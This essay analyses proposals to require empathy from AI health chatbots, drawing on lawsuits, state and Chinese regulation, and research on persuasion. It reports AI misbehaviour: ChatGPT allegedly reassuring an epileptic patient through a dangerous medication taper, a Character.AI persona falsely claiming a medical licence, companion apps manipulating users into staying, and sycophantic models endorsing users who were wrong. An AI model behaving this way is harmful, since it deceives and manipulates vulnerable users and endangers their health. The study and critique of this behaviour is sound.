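A lawsuit against OpenAI partly concerns how ChatGPT responded when a patient expressed concern about tapering her medicine. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes the February 2026 death of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for cutting her seizure medicine from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. The *New York Times* found that she expressed concern about the taper at least 158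 times. In some of those exchanges, according to the suit and press reports, ChatGPT reassured her instead of urging an immediate medical evaluation.

Her neurologist told the newspaper that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, the chatbot was already patient and soothing, and it is not clear that requiring it to show empathy would have protected her. A rule that made the company refer repeated reports of seizure symptoms to a person might have protected her.

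### Tavory and Pelled's duty to care

Tavory and Pelled propose rules of that second kind in "The Duty to Care", due to appear in the *Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law, and Ethics*. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* summarises their argument. Most AI regulation treats the patient as an independent holder of rights, who needs notice, privacy, freedom from discrimination and a remedy after harm. Tavory and Pelled think these safeguards are necessary but incomplete, because patients are often frightened, confused or reliant on someone else's judgment.

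They therefore want the law to address the whole relationship of care, including whether a worried patient can reliably reach a person and who is responsible if the advice is wrong, incomplete or too reassuring. Even a rule that keeps a "human in the loop" may achieve little if the doctor merely signs off on an automated process.

In a 2024 article, Tavory works out what this would require of companies that make mental health bots, drawing on the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. The companies would have to learn what users need, including which needs the bot cannot meet, and remain responsible for as long as people use it. They would also monitor how users respond and involve patients in the design.

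More specifically, a company would have to show that its bot works clinically where that is relevant, even if the law doesn't class the bot as a medical device. It would have to keep users' confidences to a standard closer to a therapist's. When a user seemed seriously distressed, the company would have to restrict what the bot does, bring in a qualified therapist, or direct the user to professional help, emergency services or friends and family. It would also have to plan how to end the service without harming people who relied on it, which the company behind Rachel's bot apparently did not do. Tavory suggests that ethics committees assess each product, but concedes that critics could object to a process that is optional and case by case.

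A duty to care differs from an empathy requirement, though the two overlap. Attentiveness to a person's needs resembles cognitive empathy, and Mercer and Reynolds include helpful action in their definition of clinical empathy. But the duties fall on the company, so this is not a capacity requirement. It also differs from an expression requirement, which would favour a chatbot that writes tender replies but never refers anyone, while a duty to care would favour one that writes flat replies but connects the feverish woman to a nurse.

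Tavory's proposal is closest to a human-provision requirement but is looser, because a developer might sometimes satisfy it by pointing users towards a community or their own families. The duty to care could also come to include some expressed empathy if courts held that a reasonable company does not answer a suicidal user curtly. It would require that empathy only where curtness was likely to hurt someone, which is much narrower than requiring warmth in every reply.

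### Laws against AI clinicians and therapists

State legislatures have mostly restricted what AI may claim to be and what it may do. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which covers AI that poses as a clinician, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It prohibits an AI system's advertising or functions from implying that a licensed human professional is providing the advice. Licensing boards can enforce it against companies that develop or deploy such systems, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

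A chatbot in California may therefore write "I'm worried about this symptom", but not "As your doctor, I'm worried". The boundary may be less clear in practice, because the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* says the ban covers clinical terminology and other representations that could make a consumer believe the system is acting as a licensed psychologist. A developer who trained a chatbot to sound as much like a good therapist as possible might attract the board's attention, even if the chatbot scored well on an empathy test.

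Illinois goes further with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806), which became law in August 2025. The Act counts "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress as therapeutic communication when this happens in a clinical or professional setting and is meant to address a mental, emotional or behavioural health concern. Licensed therapists may not let AI communicate with clients in this way, and nobody may offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

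Illinois therefore forbids AI to do in therapy what an expression requirement would make it do. The act exempts publicly available self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, so the woman's general-purpose chatbot could probably still acknowledge her fear.

Nevada also adopted restrictions in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to a law firm's review, Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists the same seven states. These laws come close to Montemayor's view that empathy in care should come from people. But Tavory points out that a regulator who blocks therapy bots must also consider what people will have instead.

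### The cases against Character.AI and OpenAI

Some authorities are already applying existing laws to AI. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies under the state's Medical Practice Act. The company's Character.AI service lets people chat with invented characters. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) recounts the complaint, in which an investigator told a character called Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers. In November, Holland & Knight still described the board's claims as allegations.

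Kentucky sued the same company in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual content. In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that claims of defective design and failure to warn could proceed. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Holland & Knight counts five suits settled in January 2026, brought by families who blamed chatbots for teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. Settlements may compensate families, but they don't produce a ruling on what a company owes its users.

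The largest group of cases is against OpenAI. California courts first coordinated 12 of them, and by 1 December 2026 one San Francisco judge had 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits mainly allege product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The families say OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this was a design defect.

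One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took care, whereas someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, but clinicians provide services too, and they owe special duties. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI told a federal court that it should not have to meet the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn authorities of a patient's credible threats. Lawfare counts 29 states that oblige therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 more that permit them to warn.

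The two positions are consistent, since most services aren't therapy. But if both prevail, OpenAI would have neither a manufacturer's strict liability nor a therapist's duties, and people harmed by its chatbot would have to rely largely on ordinary negligence and consumer law.

State attorneys general are already using consumer law against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general sued in June, alleging that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose illness, according to Mondaq's *Character Flaw*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more sued separately on 14 October, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger, according to *How State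 AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

### Building accountability for companies

Supporters of empathic AI can reply that these differences between people and software are not permanent. Legislatures created licences and malpractice law for doctors, and they can create equivalents for companies. Some are doing so. California's AB 1979, signed by Governor Newsom, treats businesses that offer consumer health care chatbots as providers under the state's medical confidentiality law, according to Holland & Knight.

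In one pilot, Utah lets the company Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne medicines under supervision. Physicians review every prescription at first and at least 10 per cent by the final phase. To advance, the system must match physicians' decisions 95 per cent of the time and miss none of the warning signs that should stop a prescription. The state has suspended some licensing rules for the pilot but has not protected the company from malpractice claims.

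Companies are in some ways easier to hold to account than doctors. A chat leaves a full transcript, which is how reporters could count Wan's 158 expressions of worry, whereas a consultation usually leaves only the doctor's notes. When penalties apply per violation, the total also grows with the number of users. If Illinois treated each unlawful conversation as a violation, 10,000 conversations could cost a company up to $100 million. The risk of such large penalties might also lead the company to withdraw useful services or respond to every question with a disclaimer.

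Whether holding AI companies accountable would bring the benefits of a clinician's empathy depends on how accountability contributes to those benefits. If patients do better because accountable clinicians follow up, liability could help by making companies provide the same follow-up, even if patients don't know about the liability. If patients do better because they believe the clinician has a personal stake in them, a large company's legal exposure may be a poor substitute. A patient who knows that OpenAI could be sued has a reason to trust its advice a little more, but not much reason to feel that anyone there is worried about her.

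## Empathy as a means of manipulation

A chatbot can sound worried about a patient even if the company selling it isn't, and she may trust it more as a result. Suppose the woman with the biopsy report types that she has read it four times, and the chatbot replies that she must be frightened. Because it is right about her fear, she may conclude that it understands her case and is on her side. She then mentions things she had left out, such as her lapsed insurance, and becomes more willing to follow its next suggestion. This benefits her if the chatbot suggests calling the clinic, but if it suggests a premium subscription, its expression of sympathy has helped the company make a sale.

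The evidence for this sequence is suggestive. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites research in which people who treated software as a social being disclosed more data, trusted it more and complied more. But software can seem human without being empathic, and in the Chinese health chatbot study described earlier, empathic wording barely changed what people disclosed.

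In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to discuss personal matters with a commercial chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. The first group's ratings of the AI's empathy rose by about 26 percentage points, and they reported feeling more comfortable talking to it about their health, though practice alone could have produced both changes.

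### Comfort, persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which gives them honest arguments they can endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason.

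Both descriptions have problems. Manipulation need not be hidden, since someone whose friend guilt-trips her into a donation may know exactly what is happening. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that defining manipulation as bypassing reason is both too broad and too narrow. For example, people often believe what they're told without consciously weighing it, but a stranger who tells you the time isn't manipulating you.

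*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) quotes a remark that bad reasons can serve a manipulator's purpose at least as well as good ones, which suggests a better test. Manipulation can then be defined as influence that plays on someone's emotions or weaknesses in judgement and would work about as well if the advice were bad for them. The invented numbers below show how much three replies might raise the chance that the woman follows a suggestion.

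| Reply | If the suggestion is good for her | If it is bad for her |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort: "This must be frightening to read alone" | 0 points | 0 points |
| Rational persuasion: a fever after a biopsy can mean infection, so get it checked tonight | +30 points | +5 points |
| Manipulation: "After everything we've shared tonight, please trust me" | +30 points | +30 points |

This definition doesn't require anyone to intend harm. By contrast, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a definition in which a manipulator acts "intentionally and covertly". OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o would not count as manipulation under that definition, because the company didn't set out to exploit anyone, but it might have had the same effect as deliberate manipulation on a user who was about to do something rash.

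Comfort can make a user more receptive to a suggestion that steers her, even if comfort alone doesn't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that emotional framing can sway judgement independently of an argument's merits. A regulator who checks each sentence separately would therefore miss cases where a kind remark comes just before a sales offer.

### What restrains a clinician

Clinicians can abuse empathy too. A cosmetic surgeon who senses that a patient is ashamed of a scar can sell her an operation by describing that shame accurately. But conflict-of-interest rules may limit what he can earn from his own recommendations or require him to disclose those earnings. Nurses and other doctors also see his patients and may notice that a surprising number chose the most expensive procedure. He also treats too few people to learn quickly which phrases sell.

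These restraints sometimes fail. A private therapist who charges by the hour has a reason to keep a patient who no longer needs her, and perhaps no colleague who would notice. But all three restraints are weak or missing for a general-purpose chatbot. The company decides how the chatbot talks and keeps the resulting revenue. No colleague sits in on the conversation, although an auditor with access to the transcripts could find patterns that a surgeon's colleagues would miss. The company can also try two phrasings on a million users each and keep the one that earns more. It could end up with a manipulative chatbot this way even if no employee decided to manipulate anyone.

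### The profit in a longer conversation

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and De Freitas et al. argue that all three reward longer use. The link between use and revenue is most direct for advertising. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of chat adds to the company's computing costs and brings in more revenue only if it makes the user more likely to renew.

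De Freitas and colleagues tested how the apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six apps, and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, with rates from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers support for wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did so. Flourish shows that a chatbot can offer support without these tactics, though one app can't establish a general rule.

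The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion replied with a randomly assigned farewell, and they could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app. The table gives averages from both experiments.

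| Reply to the user's goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in a description of the action | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
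| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |

The most effective tactic kept people only about 80 seconds longer, so the experiment is weak evidence about lasting dependence. The greater worry is that users' displeasure would discourage companies from using the clumsy tactics but not the most effective one. People who read that one were no more inclined to quit than those who read a plain farewell.

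Empathy did not produce the effect here, since each line was scripted regardless of what the user felt. The most effective line aroused curiosity, which accounted for part of the extra time people spent. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages under the other tactics, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. Rapport also seemed unimportant, because in another experiment the curiosity line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

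The most empathic reply in the main experiment was the plain farewell, which wished the user "a calm and peaceful day". Users' consideration for the chatbot, rather than its empathy towards them, may have prolonged these chats. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75 per cent of users repeated that they were leaving and 43 per cent answered politely, some reassuring the chatbot that it had been good company.

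### Whether warmth changes people's minds

A chatbot could do more damage by changing what people decide than by delaying them for a minute. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study published in *Science*, examined advice about personal conflicts and found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models sided with the person asking in 51 per cent of cases where readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

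In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot had instructions to endorse the user's actions, and the other had instructions to disapprove. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the other, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

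Companies that train models on users' ratings therefore have a reason to keep the flattery. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* adds that people judged the flattering version as objective as the other, so they may not have known they were choosing flattery.

The experiment had no neutral version, so some of the gap may exist because the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

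The researchers also tested whether warmth was responsible. In an experiment where 804 people imagined being in one of four conflicts, half of the replies had a friendly, personal style, such as "I'm here for you" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), and half sounded like a machine. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Lee told the Associated Press (2026) that a more neutral delivery "made no difference", and that what mattered was what the AI told people about their actions. However, the researchers didn't vary the style in the live chats, where the chatbot could respond to people's own feelings.

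Sycophancy may even work better without warmth. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. They grew sceptical when the chatbot both adopted their opinions and complimented them, but many found it more authentic when it adopted their opinions in a neutral tone.

Empathy could still contribute to the harm indirectly. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm makes them more likely to affirm false beliefs, so a company that trains for warmth may get more of the endorsement that caused the harm in the Stanford study.

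Sycophancy is a fault within a model, but someone can also tell a model to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested how well this works. In text chats about UK policy, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, although the debaters had prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

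The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and differences in that number accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups.

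Empathy seems less important in persuasion. Most human persuaders said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, but they persuaded people no better than those who led with information. People rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers, but they also rated it higher on every tactic the researchers asked about, so the empathy score may reflect a generally good impression.

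The researchers had instructed the models to persuade with information, so none of this shows that empathic persuasion by AI would fail. Slowing the AI down also reduced people's sense of being understood by 6.8 points, though it reduced their ratings of its arguments more, by 11.8 points.

The persuasion wasn't fully rational either. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Influence that works equally well with false claims comes close to counting as manipulation under the test above, even without an emotional appeal.

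When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on new donations. The researchers also point out that people outside a paid study rarely give a persuader 14 minutes of attention, and that how often people encounter a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Empathy might matter most by increasing this exposure. People who have grown attached to a relationship-seeking AI return to it without being paid, so its owner would have many chances to influence them. None of these studies measured whether a chatbot that users return to for comfort becomes better at changing their minds.

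### Obliging every company to build the skill

An expression requirement would make honest and dishonest companies alike build systems that recognise a user's distress and respond to it well. A dishonest company could then use that skill to sell.

The requirement would also give such a company a legal reason for having the skill. Families suing OpenAI argue that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. If investigators found that a companion app company had trained its model to detect lonely users and answer them tenderly, a court today might treat that training as evidence of exploitation. Under an expression requirement, the company could reply that the training was legally required.

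Supporters of a requirement can answer that AI models can already express empathy. De Freitas and his co-authors built their clinging companion from an ordinary GPT-4 model, and people rated a general-purpose model with no special training in empathy as more empathetic than professional fundraisers. Companies that want to exploit users' feelings have also had the strongest reason to add this skill. On this view, a rule would give manipulators little they don't already have, and it would let a regulator set standards for how companies use empathy.

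This answer is largely right about capability, but it leaves out companies whose chatbots have a plain manner because the companies have no reason to change it. An insurer's claims chatbot might ask a widow only for the date of death and the policy number. Under a broad empathy requirement, it would also have to console her, perhaps just before offering her a low settlement. The consolation could make her less likely to question the offer, even if the insurer never planned to exploit her grief.

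The point about standards is sound, but it doesn't justify requiring empathy. The law can restrict how doctors prescribe opioids without obliging every doctor to prescribe them. Likewise, it could require chatbots to let users leave when they say goodbye, or forbid emotional language in sales offers, without requiring chatbots to be warm. Cheng and her colleagues propose that regulators require behavioural audits for sycophancy before release. These audits would need to vary how prompts are phrased, because the UK AI Security Institute found almost no sycophancy when users asked questions, but scores 24 percentage points higher when they stated the same ideas.

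Supporters of an empathy requirement would do best to make it narrow. A rule could require a health chatbot to acknowledge distress that a user has expressed and then give the information she asked for. A company could not cite this rule to justify training its chatbot to beg users to stay. The experiments also give little reason to fear a single acknowledgement, since the influence on people came from endorsement, curiosity and the sheer number of claims. The risk of manipulation is therefore a weak objection to a rule this limited, though it is a serious objection to a law that simply demands empathy.

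## What existing rules ask of AI empathy, and what a requirement would have to measure

China already has a rule similar to this narrow version. Since 15 July 2026, it has required companies that offer AI companions there to respond with calming words when a user shows extreme emotion. But even that law restricts emotional AI more than it requires it, and the American, European and industry rules discussed below lean further toward restriction.

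### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like interaction services in April 2026. The measures apply to AI that imitates a person's character and ways of thinking and communicating, and offers the public continuing emotional interaction, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

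Under Article 13, a provider that finds a user in an extreme emotional state must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening situation such as self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

To do this, companies need software that recognises what users feel, so the article in effect requires a small part of cognitive empathy. The software has to notice that someone is desperate but need not understand why. The calming content may also fall short of expressed empathy. An earlier draft required developers to prepare template replies that comfort users in distress, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final text neither mentions nor forbids templates, and a message written in advance can't show understanding of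 a particular user's trouble.

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft also required companies to pass conversations about suicide to human operators. The final Article 13 names guardians and emergency contacts but not operators, so a user in crisis might get a phone call from her mother when she needs someone with training.

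Other articles limit what companies may do with the feelings their software detects. Companies may not please users so much that they become emotionally dependent, psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. They must tell users that they are talking to AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. The most effective farewell in De Freitas's experiment, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", would probably be illegal in China.

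The Measures exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants and similar tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. They probably don't cover the woman with the biopsy report when she asks a general chatbot on Friday evening what "carcinoma" means, but they may cover the same chatbot if she comes back every night through her chemotherapy. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* says the rules offer no clear way to classify a tool that becomes a confidant. The Measures also give special protection to children and older people, which leaves out a frightened patient of 45. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) also criticises the definitions, and argues that the law should consider users' mental state when it decides who is vulnerable.

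The largest companies responded by removing features. Doubao and Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, gave users about ten days' notice before closing the personas they had built. Some users had modelled theirs on dead relatives or partners. The general-purpose assistants stayed open, and so did many smaller companion apps. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at about US$30,000, which is too small to explain much of this haste. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing a service, which is a much bigger threat to an app with hundreds of millions of users.

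If a requirement to express empathy is vague, a company can comply by no longer offering the kind of service it covers. For example, a developer unsure how much warmth the law required of health chatbots might make its chatbot refuse health questions.

China does want AI that handles emotion well. 董 and 汪 quote its 2017 plan for AI, which calls for assistants that can interact emotionally and accurately understand people's needs. The Measures encourage companies to offer companionship to older people. But these are industrial goals, and companies can still legally make a chatbot with a plain manner.

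### American and European limits

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and requires their operators to have protocols against producing content about suicide or self-harm. New York's S3008C mainly requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer. As Just Security describes these laws, an operator could comply with a notice, a content filter and a crisis line number, even if the chatbot showed no empathy. Laws in Oregon and Washington State that take effect in January 2027 also ban some manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as messages in which the chatbot acts as if it has been abandoned.

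*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the Californian and New York laws with China's draft. In 辛's account, American legislators treat AI as a neutral tool, let adults decide how close to get to it, and step in only to prevent extremes such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design. An expression requirement would be closer to the Chinese approach, since it would dictate how the AI speaks in a conversation that an adult has chosen to have.

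The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that manipulate people's decisions or exploit their vulnerabilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*. It also prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that this second ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. In other settings, the Act allows emotion recognition from such data but classes it as high-risk.

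The ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, so a university's support chatbot may infer from a student's typed messages that she is afraid. It may not infer this from the tremor in her voice unless the medical exception applies. Under the European Commission's guidelines, therapeutic uses qualify for that exception only if the system is a certified medical device, and monitoring people for stress or burnout does not qualify. One reason for caution, according to the Act's recitals, is that emotion recognition has a weak scientific basis and limited reliability.

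A general duty to be empathic could put companies in conflict with this law. If the duty covered voice assistants at work, the obvious way to comply would be to detect distress in users' voices, which the Act prohibits in the workplace. A duty that applied only when users put their distress into words would avoid this conflict.

### The IEEE standards

The engineering association IEEE has written two documents on emulated empathy, which its working group describes as "how AI appears to understand the way people feel" and reacts to it. *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024) gives guidance on developing, deploying and retiring systems that emulate empathy. *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), known as 7014.1, extends that guidance to general-purpose AI that companies market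 as companions, assistants or co-pilots.

Both are about how to behave if you build a system that seems empathic, and neither requires a system to be empathic. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* lists what the 29 recommendations in 7014.1 cover, including dependence, flattery, grief and crises. One principle is "AI performs care, it doesn't feel it", and the lab says that neither design nor regulation should blur the two. A capacity requirement would go against this principle, and an expression requirement would respect it only if it stopped companies from presenting the expression as a feeling.

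The standards are voluntary but still relevant to the law. The lab, whose work supported 7014.1, offers that standard to courts as evidence of reasonable design. A family suing over a chatbot that encouraged dependence could argue that the company ignored published good practice. *Emulated Empathy* (McStay, 2025) examines whether a soft-law standard is enough to counter risks such as manipulation and the sale of people's inner lives. McStay chaired the group that wrote 7014.1.

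Of all these rules, only China's Article 13 requires anything like comfort, and it does so only when a user is in serious distress.

### What a regulator could test

A legislature that wanted more than this would need a test with a pass mark. Behavioural tests could not enforce a requirement that AI systems have a capacity for empathy, if that capacity includes feeling, because a system can write sympathetic replies whether or not it feels anything. Tests can check whether a system expresses empathy, but a system could pass any of the available ones without helping anyone.

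The cheapest method is to have proxy raters score a sample of replies. Companies could pass by making replies longer or by training their models on earlier raters' scores. To prevent this, a regulator could hold reply length constant and keep its questions secret. It could also use Ariel and Laban's method to catch a chatbot that offers only sympathy. The scores still wouldn't show whether the woman slept that night or called her clinic on Monday.

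Patients could instead fill in a scale such as the CARE measure after their own conversations. But a company can raise its score a lot without changing its chatbot, by choosing whom to ask and when. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 users like the chatbot and would give it 42 points out of 50, while the other 400 get irritated, leave early and would give it 26. The true average is 35.6, but if the questionnaire appears only at the end of a completed conversation, the company reports 42. That 6.4-point gain is more than four times ChatGPT's lead over neurologists in the multiple sclerosis study.

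Medicare's hospital survey avoids some of these problems by sampling patients at random and waiting at least two days after discharge. A similar delay would let the woman rate the chatbot's reassurance after she had seen her doctor. But the delay wouldn't help if the reassurance had kept her from seeing the doctor, and flattery would still raise scores, as it did in the Stanford experiment.

Scales written for software, such as the Chatbot Compassion Quotient of 2025, have a similar problem. Once a regulator publishes the items and the pass mark, developers can train their models to satisfy them.

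Patient outcomes are harder to fake, but not if a company only has to show that its users improve. People tend to open a health chatbot when they feel unusually bad, and most would feel better later anyway. If a person's anxiety is $Y_1$ when she starts, the average in the population is $\mu$, and the correlation between anxiety now and a week later is $r$, her expected anxiety a week later is

$$E(Y_2) = \mu + r\,(Y_1 - \mu)$$

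If scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and scores a week apart have a correlation of 0.5, someone who starts at 65 will on average score 57.5 a week later. That is an improvement of 0.75 standard deviations even if the chatbot has no effect, and it is nearly seven times the benefit in Kelley's trials of clinicians.

A randomised control group removes this illusion, but the company can still choose to measure an outcome that favours its product. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran a two-week trial of an AI counsellor with 202 people. Users' depression, anxiety and loneliness improved compared with a control group. A human-like version of the counsellor relieved loneliness more, while a version without human-like design reduced stress more. A company selling either version would want the regulator to measure the outcome on which its version did better.

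Even an honest outcome test is awkward for supporters of an empathy requirement, because a chatbot could pass it without showing empathy. Suppose one company's plain chatbot relieves patients' anxiety as much as another's warm one because it explains pathology reports more clearly. A regulator who cares about anxiety has no reason to fail the plain chatbot. If it passes, the law requires health chatbots to help people, whether or not they do so through empathy.

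Supporters can reply that regulators need a quicker measure than outcome trials. Doctors judge blood pressure drugs partly by how much they lower blood pressure, because earlier trials linked lowering it to fewer strokes. An empathy score could similarly substitute for health outcomes if chatbots with higher scores reliably produced healthier patients. The relationship-seeking trial is discouraging, since feeling better understood did not make people healthier.

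### Narrower rules

Several narrower rules would address the same worries, and most need fewer steps of the six-step argument. Every rule needs its own version of steps 4 and 5, because it must produce the required conduct without unacceptable drawbacks. The table shows which of the earlier steps each rule needs.

| Rule | Steps it needs, besides 4 and 5 | Steps it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Show empathy, for patients' health | 3, and also 1 and 2 while direct evidence from chatbots is thin | None for now |
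| Recognise distress | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Hand over to a person in an emergency | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Do not claim feelings | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Do not trade accuracy for warmth | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Guarantee access to a human who can offer empathy | 1 and 2, if the aim is better health | 3 |

Recognising distress is useful if it leads to help, whatever empathy does for patients in clinics, but software that does this will also raise false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in real danger, and the software catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of the others. It will then raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 conversations, of which about 20 are false. A false alarm may not matter much if it only produces a calming message and a helpline number, but it matters a great deal if it leads to a call to the user's mother. It therefore makes sense that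 China reserves that step for users who clearly show they are in danger. A regulator would have to limit both missed cases and false alarms, because otherwise a company could pass by flagging everyone.

Handing users over to staff is expensive for the same reason. At 21 alarms per 1,000 conversations, a service with 10 million conversations a week would send about 209,000 of them to a person. If each took ten minutes, the company would need about 1,000 staff working 35 hours a week on these conversations alone. The company might be tempted to give users a phone number that nobody answers, but an inspector can easily check by setting off an alarm and timing how long it takes to reach someone.

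A ban on claiming feelings would stop a chatbot from writing "I'm worried about this symptom", but the chatbot could still write "This symptom needs attention tonight". An auditor could search transcripts for violations, but would have to decide whether a conventional "I'm sorry to hear that" counts. The ban complements laws like California's that stop AI from posing as a clinician. If patients get healthier because they half-believe that the software cares (step 3), the ban takes some of that benefit away. Montemayor and colleagues would accept the loss, since they think the benefit depends on deception.

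The rule on accuracy would be the easiest to test, because it needs no patients. A regulator could put the same medical questions to a company's warm model and to a plain version of it, and include some in which the user is sad or states a false belief. If both versions have an error rate of about $e$, and $m$ is the largest rise the regulator will tolerate, each version has to answer roughly

$$n = \frac{12.4\,e(1-e)}{m^2}$$

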